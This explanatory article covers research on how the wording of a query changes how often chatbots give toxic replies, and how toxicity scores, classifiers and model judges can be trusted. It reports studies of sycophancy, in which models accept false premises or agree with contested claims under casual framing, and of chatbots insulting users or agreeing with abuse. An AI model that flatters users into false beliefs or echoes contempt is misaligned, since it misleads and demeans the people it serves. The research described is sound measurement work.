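# How the framing of a query changes the toxicity of chatbot replies

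## Why the wording of a question can change a chatbot's tone

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary written language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text using very large collections of it, mostly web pages. The same chatbot may answer one question about a group of people courteously and a closely related question with an insult. The difference may come from the question's opening words, the group it names, an assumption it contains, or instructions that the user never sees.

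Researchers call rude, abusive or hateful language toxic, and since about 2020 they have tried to measure how much a chatbot's toxicity depends on the text it receives. Companies have withdrawn chatbots over abusive replies, most famously Microsoft's Tay in 2016, and they need to know what causes such replies to prevent them. Many of the most-cited figures come from chatbots of 2020 to 2023, which were small by current standards, so the figures are better evidence about older chatbots than about current ones.

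### How a reply comes about

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. In their toy example with a four-word vocabulary, the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the text "So long and thanks for". The software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete.

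Let c stand for everything that comes before the reply, and w₁ to wₙ for the tokens of the reply itself. The probability of the whole reply is then a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Since the preceding text, c, appears in every factor, changing any part of it can shift the probability of every possible reply. The early tokens of a reply also influence the rest of it, because a hostile first phrase becomes part of the text that the model continues.

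Such shifts are hard to see from a single conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply opens with an insult once in 1,000 times after one wording and once in 50 after another. Most people who tried both wordings would get two polite replies and notice no difference. But 10,000 queries with each wording would produce about 10 insults for the first and 200 for the second, so researchers report rates over many replies. The rates also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. In the textbook's example, halving the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.44 to 0.59 and makes the least likely ones rarer.

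The text before a reply comes from several sources. The operator of the service writes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. The software adds it without showing it to the user. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4, which Jurafsky and Martin quote, ran to 1,700 words and included an instruction to use a natural, warm tone in emotional conversations. The earlier turns of the conversation, if there are any, come next, followed by the current *query*, which is what the user sends in one turn.

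A *prefix is* text placed before the rest of the input, either the opening words of a query or an instruction ahead of the whole conversation. *Framing* is how a request is worded, apart from its subject. "How do landlords set rents?" and "Why do landlords set such unfair rents?" have the same subject, but only the second implies that the rents are unfair. A *persona* is a character or identity that an instruction tells the model to adopt, such as a patient teacher or a grumpy pirate. *Adversarial prompting* is writing queries to draw out replies that the developer wants to prevent. Users can also trigger many wording effects by accident.

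Training also affects how strongly the preceding text influences the reply. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an *instruction-tuned model* by training it further on requests with suitable answers, and usually on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one, so that it follows requests and declines some of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has learned to write many characters from the people and fictional figures in the training text. On this account, further training refines one character, the helpful Assistant, and the model still works by predicting what that character would write. If this is right, the model can still produce ruder characters, and unusual text before the reply could make them more likely. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, are unsure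 how complete the account is.

### What counts as toxic

Most studies count insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks (abuse aimed at people for their race, religion, gender or a similar trait). *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives typical definitions. Profanity covers swearing and obscenity. An insult is inflammatory or negative language toward a person or group, and a threat includes encouragement of violence or self-harm. A personal attack is abuse directed at someone instead of a reply to their argument.

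Much of the research has relied on Perspective, a free Google service that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. (The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment broadly, as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive somebody out of the discussion. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022), a much-cited study of chatbots, defines toxicity more narrowly, as "offensive language that involves hate or violent content", but measures it with Perspective's scores. A friendly reply with a swear word in it could therefore be counted as toxic in the study without meeting its definition.

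People also disagree about how toxic particular sentences are. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated texts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. One source of such gaps is reclaimed language, abusive words that a community has adopted for its own friendly use. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies how moderation software handles these words, and treats disagreement between raters as information about how different communities read a text. It also cites a finding that amateur raters label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after the same training.

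Raters can also fail to label hateful speech as hateful. Research reviewed in *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) found this more likely when raters hold negative beliefs about the group targeted. So a count of toxic replies depends partly on who supplied the labels. This is a problem for research on framing because many of its test questions name groups that raters are especially likely to disagree about. In *ModelCitizens*, total disagreement was highest for texts about Black and LGBTQ+ people.

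### Starting the abuse, agreeing with it, and posing as an expert

A chatbot can cause harm without being rude. *SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) sorts the failures of conversational systems into three kinds, with names that remain in use. In the instigator effect, the system produces the harmful content itself, for example by insulting a user who asks about the weather. In the yea-sayer effect, the user says something abusive and the system agrees or otherwise responds badly. In the impostor effect, the system gives a false impression of what it is or what it can do, for example by giving unsafe medical advice as confidently as a doctor would.

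Research on how framing affects toxicity deals mainly with the instigator effect and, when a query contains a hostile assumption, the yea-sayer effect. Bad medical advice is a separate problem because it can be polite.

Agreement with abuse is the harder of the two to measure. A reply such as "Yes, that's so true" is harmless on its own but offensive after an insult to somebody's religion, so a classifier that reads only the reply will miss the offense. Human judges also struggle. Dinan and colleagues cite an attempt to label whether a reply agreed with the message before it, in which agreement between raters was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

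To test for the instigator effect, Dinan and colleagues ran five systems of the time, including two sizes of Facebook's BlenderBot, on four sets of 180 inputs. The sets ranged from innocuous small talk through ordinary Twitter posts and abusive messages to conversations in which people had deliberately goaded a bot. The small talk was included to catch unprovoked abuse. Unsafe replies often became more common as the inputs got worse, but some systems produced fewer flagged replies to the goading than to plain abuse, perhaps because the goading was subtler and either the chatbot or the classifier missed it. Hostile input is therefore one influence on a chatbot's tone.

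### Why framing might matter

The wording of a question can change a chatbot's tone because the model conditions its reply on the preceding text, but this does not explain which features of the wording cause the change. Researchers have offered several explanations, three of which recur.

One reason is the topic of the question. If people mostly write about a subject in anger, a model trained on their writing will give angry words a higher probability whenever the subject comes up. Suppose a user asks neutrally, "What do you think of football referees?" Much of what fans post about referees is complaint, so a scornful reply may be more likely than it would be if the question were about librarians. Google found a similar association in Perspective, its tool for scoring the toxicity of text, which gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned identities. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*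 describes an audit showing that raters had labelled as toxic most of the training comments containing terms for race, religion and gender. Perspective does not write text, so the audit is only indirect evidence about chatbots, but a chatbot trained on similar comments learns from the same skewed sample.

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) provides more direct evidence that training text affects tone. In its experiments with models meant to answer hateful posts, adding ordinary Reddit exchanges to one model's training text raised the share of toxic replies from 0.8% to 13.3%. The experiment varied the source of the text but did not isolate any topic, so it supports only half of the explanation. Many developers try to remove abuse from training text, but Jurafsky and Martin note that models trained on filtered text are somewhat less toxic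 and also worse at recognising toxicity.

Another explanation is that the reply takes on the question's premise. If somebody asks, "Why are cyclists so selfish?", a direct answer has to give reasons why cyclists are selfish, which demeans them however politely it is worded. A better reply disputes the premise, but models often fail to do that. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models in German about the positions of political parties, sometimes directly and sometimes with a false position built into the question. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41% of its replies to the loaded questions and rejected it in 38%; the remaining replies were unclear. Ignorance cannot be the whole reason, because even where GPT-4o had answered every direct question on a point correctly, it rejected the falsehood in all three attempts only 53% of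 the time.

A chatbot's reply also depends on how firmly the query states its premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, left 26 to 42% of false premises unchallenged overall, and 37 to 70% at the strongest level. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users, which rises as users move from questions to statements to convictions. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which first-person phrasing strengthened sycophancy. These findings concern agreement with facts and opinions. A model that accepts a false claim about party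 policy may not accept a contemptuous claim about a group of people as readily, because developers train models specifically against accepting contemptuous claims.

The remaining explanation is that chatbots imitate the user's register, the level of formality and politeness in which somebody writes. A user who types "oi genius, explain these daft parking rules" may get banter back, and banter turns into insult more easily than formal prose does. Chatbots do copy their users' language. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely one side of a conversation is to use a kind of word when the other side has just used it. In real ChatGPT transcripts in English, the increase for common nouns averaged 0.44 for the chatbot and 0.14 for its users. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, studied sixteen models and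 found that instruction-tuned models generally copied less than base models, which suggests that later training reduces the copying but doesn't eliminate it.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) addresses toxicity more directly than research on nouns and pronouns does. It describes toxic replies that often matched the prompt's category of toxicity, such as profanity in response to profanity, but whose severity followed no clear pattern. Because these replies were hand-picked, they cannot show how often a rude query gets a rude answer.

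These explanations are compatible, and several may apply to a single change of wording. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with 93% of a set of contested statements when the prompt set up a chat between casual friends, but with only 5% under a neutral prompt and 2% under a prompt asking for an expert's honest assessment. The casual prompt changed the register, but it also gave the model a persona and made agreement the friendly thing to do. To test the explanations separately, an experimenter has to change the subject while keeping the rest of the sentence, remove the premise while keeping the subject, or change a query's politeness without changing its content.

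### Correlation, cause and occurrence

Researchers have studied the problem in several ways, which support different kinds of conclusion. Some feed a chatbot very large numbers of online forum comments and look for what the comments that receive toxic replies have in common. This can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test, but it shows only correlations, because a comment about politics differs from a comment about films in vocabulary, mood and grammar all at once.

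In a controlled experiment, the experimenter changes one element of the text and keeps the rest fixed. If the experimenter samples enough replies to each version, a difference in their toxicity shows that the element caused it, at least for the models and sentences tested. These experiments don't show whether users ever write such sentences. News reports, company statements and published transcripts show that deployed chatbots have given real people abusive replies. But these records seldom include how many harmless replies the same system gave in the same week, and the operator may have rewritten the system prompt shortly before the abusive replies.

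## How toxicity is scored, and how far the scores can be trusted

Studies of framing often produce more replies than people could read, so researchers usually score them with software. For most of the past decade that software was Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Most published claims that one wording draws more abuse than another therefore depend on what Perspective's scores measure.

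### How Perspective produces a score

A researcher sends Perspective a piece of text and names the attributes to score. Toxicity is the main one, and the others include severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. The service returns a number from 0 to 1 for each attribute requested. The comment in the sample request in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* gets 0.9 for toxicity. Researchers have mostly used only the toxicity score.

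Jigsaw trained the underlying models on millions of comments from sites such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. Between three and ten crowdsourced raters tagged each comment as toxic or not, according to a copy of Google's documentation on the site of the software project ModsysML. Each comment's label was the share of raters who tagged it as toxic, so a comment tagged as toxic by six of ten raters was labeled 0.6. The models learned to predict this label from the text alone.

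A score of 0.7 should mean that about 7 in 10 readers would find the text toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) and many other studies use this interpretation. The score does not measure severity, because a comment's label depends only on how many raters called it toxic. For example, a mild put-down that all ten raters tag as toxic gets a label of 1, while a much worse veiled threat that only five of them recognise gets 0.5.

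The severe toxicity attribute helps a little. Discourse, which makes forum software, gives the example of an affectionate message containing a swear word, which the standard model flags and the severe model doesn't. But the severe model's score is also a probability, so it has the same problem.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that even the "7 in 10 readers" interpretation is too strong. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set in which half the comments were toxic, which is rare in real collections. On such a set, a well-calibrated score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that the text is toxic. If only 5% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of (7/3) × (5/95), or about 1 to 8, a probability of 11%.

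*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey of 17,280 people, found a gap in the same direction. It counted a comment as toxic if the median participant rated it at least "moderately toxic". By that standard, non-toxic comments outnumbered toxic ones in every band of Perspective scores, even the highest, and only about 37% of comments in the band starting at 0.8 were toxic. One compliment containing a swear word scored 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic. The standard probably exaggerates the gap because it excludes comments that people found slightly toxic.

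Perspective has two further limits that particularly affect chatbot research. It scores each text in isolation, so it cannot detect when a bland reply agrees with an abusive query. It also scores only the first 501 characters, which Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation does not mention. The short replies of 2020 chatbots fitted easily within that length, but current chatbots often write several paragraphs, and Perspective would miss any insult after the cutoff.

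### From scores to a result

Researchers have several ways to turn a pile of scores into a result. Suppose a chatbot gives n replies under one framing, with toxicity scores s₁ to sₙ. The two simplest measures are:

mean score = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

toxicity rate = (number of replies with a score of at least t) / n

Here t is a threshold that the researcher picks. Chatbot studies often use 0.5, as Si and colleagues did. Google's documentation suggests that social scientists try 0.7 or 0.9. Much of the chatbot literature therefore counts replies as toxic even when their scores fall below the thresholds Google suggests.

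Two other measures became popular through RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences that researchers released in 2020 to test language models. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, set out both. *Expected maximum toxicity* takes k replies to each query, usually 25, keeps the highest score among them and averages these highest scores over all the queries. It describes the worst reply that a persistent user is likely to see. The other measure is the share of queries that draw at least one toxic reply in k attempts. If each reply to a query is toxic with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is:

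P(at least one toxic reply in k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 25, this comes to 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. HELM, a widely used benchmark from Stanford, draws only five replies per query, so it would give the same chatbot a score of about 5%. A reader who compares the two figures without checking k would think one chatbot was four times as abusive as the other.

The formula applies to one query at a time, and queries differ in how often they draw toxic replies. Two chatbots could each have an overall toxicity rate of 1%. If the first gives a toxic reply to any query 1% of the time, about 22% of queries will draw at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts. If the second always gives toxic replies to one query in a hundred and never to the others, that share stays at 1% however many replies the researcher collects. Researchers studying framing need to know whether toxic replies are spread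 thinly across queries or come from a few, and they can tell when both the overall rate and the share of queries with at least one toxic reply are reported.

Toxicity measures can also disagree about which of two framings is worse. Suppose four replies under framing A score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and four replies under framing B score 0.45 each. Framing B has the higher mean score (0.45 against 0.3), but framing A has the higher maximum (0.9 against 0.45).

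| Measure | Framing A | Framing B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity rate, threshold 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| Toxicity rate, threshold 0.4 | 25% | 100% |
| Highest score of the four | 0.90 | 0.45 |

B has the higher mean, while A has the higher maximum and, at the usual threshold, the higher rate. If the threshold drops to 0.4, B has the higher rate as well. The measures differ because A produces one reply that nearly everybody would find toxic, while B produces four that divide readers. A company worried about screenshots of its chatbot insulting someone would consider A the worse framing, but a researcher who wants to know whether the general tone has worsened would choose B.

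### How many replies a rare event needs

Most chatbots rarely give toxic replies, so a small test can easily miss them. If a framing has a true toxicity rate of 1%, a test of 300 replies will contain no toxic ones about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A researcher who finds none in 300 can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. When none of n replies are toxic, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 replies with none toxic.

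If one framing draws toxic replies 2% of the time and another 1%, an experimenter needs about 2,300 replies to each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Experiments with a few dozen replies per framing can detect only very large differences.

The replies also have to be separate pieces of evidence. Three hundred replies to one question give a good estimate for that question but little information about other questions with the same framing. Repeating a query adds no evidence under some settings. For example, the chatbots that Si and colleagues tested used beam search, which looks for the most probable reply and so gives the same answer each time.

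### How often the scores are wrong

Si and colleagues checked their classifiers against people. Three of the paper's authors independently marked 950 sentences, a mixture of queries and replies from five chatbots, as toxic or non-toxic. The paper reports pairwise agreement of 92.9%, but this sounds better than it is, because most of the sentences were harmless and two people who nearly always answer "non-toxic" will agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for that:

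κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators' kappa was 0.63, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. But the annotators were colleagues on the same project, and strangers would probably have agreed less.

The researchers then treated the majority vote as correct and calculated each classifier's precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that people called toxic. Recall is the share of human-labeled toxic sentences that the classifier flagged. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the classifier's toxic count to the human count.

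| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Sentences flagged for every 100 that people called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.53 | 0.64 | 121 |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 0.78 | 0.27 | 35 |
| ToxicBert | 0.43 | 0.65 | 151 |

Annotators judged nearly half of the sentences Perspective flagged to be harmless, and Perspective missed over a third of those they found toxic. These errors partly cancelled out, so its total was only about a fifth too high. The dialogue safety classifier, which was built for conversations, was usually right when it flagged a sentence but found only about a quarter of the toxic ones. (The paper's text gives this share, the recall, as 0.21, but 0.27 fits its other figures better.) Two studies of the same chatbot could report toxicity rates that differ by more than a factor of three just because they used different classifiers.

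Perspective agreed with ToxicBert on 96% of decisions, but two classifiers can agree because they make the same mistakes. The published disagreements between Perspective and the annotators suggest what those mistakes might be. Perspective flagged a sentence telling someone they looked silly, which the annotators did not consider toxic, and missed one whose speaker claimed to know no successful Black people. It seems to respond more to rude words than to contemptuous claims, so it could miss the politely worded contempt that a loaded question may well draw.

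Errors of this kind usually make framings look more alike than they are. Suppose a classifier catches 64% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (the second figure is invented). If the true rates under two framings are 5% and 0.5%, the classifier will report about 4.2% and 1.3%, so a tenfold difference shrinks to a threefold one. A researcher who knows both error rates can undo the damage:

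true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This works only if the error rates are the same under both framings, and the rates may differ when the framings name different groups of people.

### When the name of a group raises the score

Naming a group can raise a text's toxicity score even if the text is friendly. This is the most serious confound for research on framing, because a chatbot's reply usually repeats the name of the group in the question. A researcher who asks about two groups may get equally civil answers and still find that one set scores higher.

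AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave a 32% probability of toxicity to a sentence in which the speaker agreed with the previous comment "as a Black woman", but only 3% when the phrase was changed to "as a French man". The model learned to treat the words themselves as a warning sign because of the skew that Google's own audit found in the training comments. Writing style can have a similar effect. Hartmann and colleagues cite findings that Perspective flags African-American English as toxic too often.

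Jigsaw tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless examples from Wikipedia to a training set of 127,820, according to its slides on the site of the conference organiser Data Council. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) found that Perspective had improved greatly in three years but still had worrying biases. The size of the effect therefore depends on when researchers scored the replies, and a correction worked out in 2020 may not suit scores from 2024.

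An experimenter can measure the effect by swapping names in the replies as well as in the questions. Let r_A be the replies to questions about group A, r_B the replies to questions about group B, and s(r, g) the average score of a set of replies after the researcher has put the name of group g into them. The observed difference then splits into two parts:

s(r_A, A) − s(r_B, B) = [s(r_A, A) − s(r_A, B)] + [s(r_A, B) − s(r_B, B)]

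The first bracket compares identical replies with different names, so it measures only the classifier's reaction to the name. The second compares different replies with the same name, which is much closer to what the experimenter wants to know. Suppose the replies about A have an average toxicity score of 0.40 and those about B average 0.22. If the replies about A average 0.25 when A's name is replaced with B's, then 0.15 of the 0.18 gap comes from the classifier and 0.03 from the chatbot.

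The method has its limits. A reply about the history of slavery makes no sense with "Norwegians" in it, and some remarks are insulting only when they refer to a particular group. Replacing every name with a neutral word such as "people" avoids nonsense, but it also hides identity attacks from the classifier. So an experimenter still needs people to label a random sample of replies for each group, which gives separate error rates to put into the correction formula. (Translation adds a further source of error, since, as *Toxic Bias* (2023) found, Perspective scores German text as more toxic.)

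### A changing tool and its closure

Perspective's scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained its models, often without telling users. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by running the same RealToxicityPrompts texts through Perspective again in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of sentences scoring above 0.75 fell from about 25,000 to about 5,000.

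The retraining also changed comparisons between models. HELM, then about six months old, had published toxicity results for 37 language models, each scored when it was added to the benchmark. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored replies, and 24 models changed places in the ranking by toxicity rate. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, although its replies were the same.

A comparison of two framings is fairly safe from changes in Perspective if the researcher scores all the replies at the same time, but comparisons between studies are not. If a 2021 paper reports a toxicity rate of 8% and a 2024 paper reports 4%, chatbots may have become less toxic, or Perspective may have become more lenient. Studies of harmless queries that draw toxic replies have an extra difficulty, because they also use Perspective to decide which queries count as harmless. Pozzobon and colleagues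 found that pairing old scores for prompts with new scores for replies made models look less toxic than using new scores for both.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter training text. Their main concern is circularity. A developer may use Perspective to filter a model's training text and then use it again to score the trained model. If Perspective wrongly rates friendly messages between gay men as toxic, the filter removes them and the model never learns to write that way. The final scores cannot reveal the loss, because they contain the same error. Some researchers also trained new classifiers on data labelled with Perspective's scores, then judged those classifiers by how well they agreed with Perspective.

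After Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to rescore an old study's replies or test a new chatbot on the old scale. The closure notice lists lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and includes no offer of direct help with moving to another service. To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A researcher can run a new classifier on the same texts and estimate which of its scores corresponds to 0.5 on Perspective. This conversion will be least reliable for text unlike anything in the archive, and the long, careful replies of current chatbots may fall into that group.

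### Open classifiers and graded scales

The nearest substitute for Perspective is Detoxify, a free classifier that researchers can download and keep, so its scores need not change over time. It was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity as Perspective's. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) compared scores for tweets and found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, against 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. The higher correlation makes Detoxify a convenient replacement but is little evidence of its accuracy, because the two classifiers share training data. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

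OpenAI's service is free but closed, and the company can change the underlying model, as Jigsaw did. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are open models that take a written policy along with the text and classify whether the text violates it. Companies mainly use these models to block text, but researchers can also use them to score chatbot replies against a precise definition of toxicity, which was not possible with Perspective. Researchers who use different policies will measure different things, even if they all report a "toxicity rate".

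None of these tools directly measures how bad a toxic reply is, so several recent projects have used graded scales. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses a five-step scale for chatbot replies. Step 1 covers hate speech, threats and insults, step 2 covers condescension and hostile undertones, step 3 covers clumsy or slightly rude wording, and step 5 covers polite and neutral replies. Higher scores are better, the reverse of Perspective. The scale separates degrees of rudeness well, but it hardly separates degrees of serious abuse, because a playground insult and a call for violence both fall on step 1.

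*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) had people rate model replies by the harm they could cause instead of by their tone. Annotators gave over 82,000 ratings on a five-point scale, from no harm to severe and possibly irreversible damage. On this scale, a polite reply that gives dangerous instructions scores worse than one that only swears. That makes sense for safety in general, but it would hide most of the changes in tone that framing research looks for.

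Some scales mix severity with doubt. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) put a question to language models with four options in this order: not toxic, hard to say, toxic and very toxic. "Hard to say" describes the rater's uncertainty, yet it sits on the scale as if it were a mild degree of toxicity. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, has a similar problem in numerical form. Its method gives five labels from safe to harmful the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and averages them according to how probable the model thinks each label is:

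severity score = Σ (value of label × probability of label)

A text scores 0.5 if the model confidently places it in the middle category, but also if the model assigns equal probability to its being completely safe or seriously harmful. Reporting the share of replies in each category avoids confusing these two cases and doesn't assume that the categories are equally far apart.

### Language models as judges

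Many researchers now use a large language model to score toxicity. They give it a reply and a description of the scale, and ask for a rating. If they also include the query, the model can in principle recognise when a reply agrees with an insult. It can also rate severity if asked.

In the largest recent comparison on toxicity, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), a representative sample of people rated 521 sentences from 1 to 7, with 15 raters per sentence. The study then tested ten models as judges, each with three prompts and four number scales, for a total of 120 versions. The judges' average score was encouragingly close to the human average, differing by 0.16 points. Detoxify and Perspective rated the sentences 1.03 and 0.82 points too low, respectively.

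The comparison is slightly biased against the classifiers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the scores from 0–1 to 1–7 and compared them with human ratings of how toxic each sentence was. Perspective estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic, so part of the gap may come from treating a probability as a degree of toxicity. Another model, Grok 4.1, wrote the test sentences to cover a range of toxicity, and real replies to awkwardly framed questions could be harder to judge.

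Errors on single sentences are also larger than the small average error suggests, because ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. In 83% of the versions, the typical error on a sentence was over half a point. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences as more toxic than people did by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral". Changing only the scale moved a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points, and the choice of model mattered most. A difference of half a point between two framings could be smaller than the difference between two judges. Researchers should therefore use the same judge, prompt and scale for every framing they compare, and publish all three. They should also check the judge's ratings against people's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis in which fewer than 8% of the papers on text generation that used a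 model as judge had explicitly done so.

Model judges seem to label too much text as hate speech. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a model judge with human labels on 7,838 machine-written texts and found agreement on 86.4%. The judge identified about 92% of the hateful texts. Perspective's recall was far lower in the check by Si and colleagues, though that check used different texts and a different definition. The judge's most common mistake was to label harmless text hateful. If neutral questions about a minority group produce many replies that discuss prejudice without expressing it, scores from such a judge may overstate the effect of naming the group.

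Circularity also arises when a chatbot scores its own replies. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku to score four chatbots, one of which was Claude Haiku. Earlier research has found that language models tend to rate their own writing favourably, so Haiku's good score in that test would be weak evidence of low toxicity. They rejected Perspective because an outside service can change or go offline, but Anthropic can also change or withdraw Haiku.

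A judge may also agree more with some people than with others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on texts that people of known gender, age, race and education had rated for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. When the models were not told whose view to take, their ratings came closest to those of White and college-educated people. Among instruction-tuned models, the average difference in fit between White and Black raters was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is like moving about a fifth of the ratings one step further from Black raters' answers on a five-point scale. This bias is modest but consistent, and collecting more replies will not remove it.

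Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling the judge to answer as a member of the group concerned tended to bring its ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most of all on offensiveness. Their paper illustrates the problem with a comment about abortion laws that four women rated. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose the top. Told to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on the upper half of the scale.

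A model's agreement with human raters can also depend on which group a text is about. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), a model judged replies to hateful posts. Its agreement with people on whether a reply was suitable was lowest when the post attacked women, and slightly worse than chance. No group had the lowest agreement on every measure, and some comparisons used as few as 16 pairs of replies, so the study is better evidence that agreement varies between groups than of which groups have the lowest agreement. An experiment that compares replies about women with replies about immigrants still needs a human check of the scores for each group.

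Models do better when the question is about a group's average opinion. *From Fallback to Frontline* asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic, and compared the answers with direct ratings from at least 50 members of the target group. A single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. A model can match several women because one woman's opinion is a poor guide to what women in general think, and a model's estimate varies much less from one attempt to the next. The result is compatible with Occhipinti and colleagues' findings, because their models had to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group, and a model can get the average right while missing the disagreement.

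Letting the models reason at length sometimes made their estimates worse. They drifted from predicting what people would think toward applying a rule about what counts as toxic. According to the study, models are likely to do worse on small or very specific groups, which appear less in their training data. For those groups, the study still recommends asking the people themselves.

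## What large collections of queries show

In 2022 Si and colleagues sent two million forum posts to chatbots to see which posts would draw toxic replies. The chatbots were tiny by current standards, but the reasoning still matters because one of its gaps recurs in research from 2026.

### Two million forum posts

Half the posts came from Politically Incorrect, the notoriously abusive politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The other half came from four Reddit forums: politics, worldnews, movies and funny. The researchers kept only posts of 5 to 20 words and sent each one to the chatbot as the only message in a conversation.

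Both chatbots were first trained on Reddit comments. BlenderBot-small had about 90 million parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training), and its developers then trained it on conversations meant to make it an engaging listener. TwitterBot had over 700 million parameters and further training on Twitter posts. Perspective scored every post and reply, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

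| Source of queries | Chatbot | Toxic query, toxic reply | Toxic query, non-toxic reply | Non-toxic query, toxic reply | Non-toxic query, non-toxic reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | BlenderBot | 3.17% | 24.98% | 5.21% | 66.64% |
| 4chan | TwitterBot | 4.30% | 23.87% | 2.68% | 69.15% |
| Reddit politics | BlenderBot | 1.04% | 14.91% | 0.97% | 83.08% |
| Reddit politics | TwitterBot | 2.09% | 13.86% | 1.46% | 82.59% |
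| Reddit worldnews | BlenderBot | 0.83% | 15.73% | 0.68% | 82.76% |
| Reddit worldnews | TwitterBot | 1.80% | 14.76% | 1.20% | 82.24% |
| Reddit funny | BlenderBot | 0.78% | 17.32% | 0.52% | 81.38% |
| Reddit funny | TwitterBot | 1.68% | 16.42% | 1.03% | 80.87% |
| Reddit movies | BlenderBot | 0.51% | 12.38% | 0.45% | 86.66% |
| Reddit movies | TwitterBot | 1.04% | 11.85% | 0.84% | 86.27% |

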